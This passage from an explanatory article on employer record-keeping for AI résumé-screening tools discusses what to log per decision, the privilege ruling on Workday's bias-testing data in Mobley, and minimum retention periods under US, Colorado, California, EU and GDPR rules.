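| tool version, with the pass mark and who set it | the −0.3 weight and the 0.40 mark were in force that day |
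| inputs | the tool received "two years out of work" and no reason |
| output | a score of 0.29 |
| evidence opened, with times | the reviewer didn't open the letter and spent 30 seconds on the file |
| reviewer | who she was, and what training and authority she had |
| reasons | what she wrote before the rejection went out |
| outcome | what the firm sent him, and when |

An investigator could use these seven entries to tell whether the reviewer was careless, the firm gave her no time, or the provider hid the effect of gaps. If the reviewer's note is missing, the firm shouldn't write one later, because nobody will be able to tell whether it records her reasons or an excuse.

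The employer has to keep the tool's output as well as the means of reproducing it, because a language model can give a different answer to the same résumé on a second run. It should also record when the tool did not score someone. In *Mobley*, whether the tool scored a person could end or confirm many people's claims. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026) observe in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* that a case can draw attention to how the employer described its screening, even if the court never has to decide whether the employer used AI.

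Some records exist but are protected from disclosure. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge in *Mobley* refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The privilege is useful because companies might test less if they had to give their opponents every bad result. But a company generally can't rely on a test in its defence and keep the same test secret, so an employer that wants credit for testing should plan to have some results it is willing to disclose.

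The minimum periods for keeping records vary a good deal.

| Rule | What must be kept | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US federal employment rules | a private employer's applications and personnel records | one year from the record or the decision, whichever is later, and until the end of any case |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | records that show compliance, including version identifiers and changelogs | three years |
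| California, Civil Rights Council regulations | applications, personnel records and data from automated systems | four years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk tools (from December 2027 for employment) | automatic logs | six months |
| | the provider's technical documentation | ten years after the tool goes on the market |

Colorado's period applies to providers as well as employers. Argento and colleagues put the maximum civil penalty at $20,000 for each violation of the act.

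These are minimums, and the shorter ones can run out before a dispute starts. The proposed classes in *Mobley* cover six years of applications to hundreds of employers. The plaintiffs sued Workday and not those employers, so many of the employers may have had no reason to keep anything beyond the legal period. An American employer with applicants in several states could sensibly keep all seven entries for four years, and stop deleting as soon as someone complains. An employer in Europe can't keep them indefinitely, because the GDPR allows a company to hold personal data only for as long as it needs them. It has to choose a period it can justify, such as the time in which an applicant could still bring a claim, and then delete the file.
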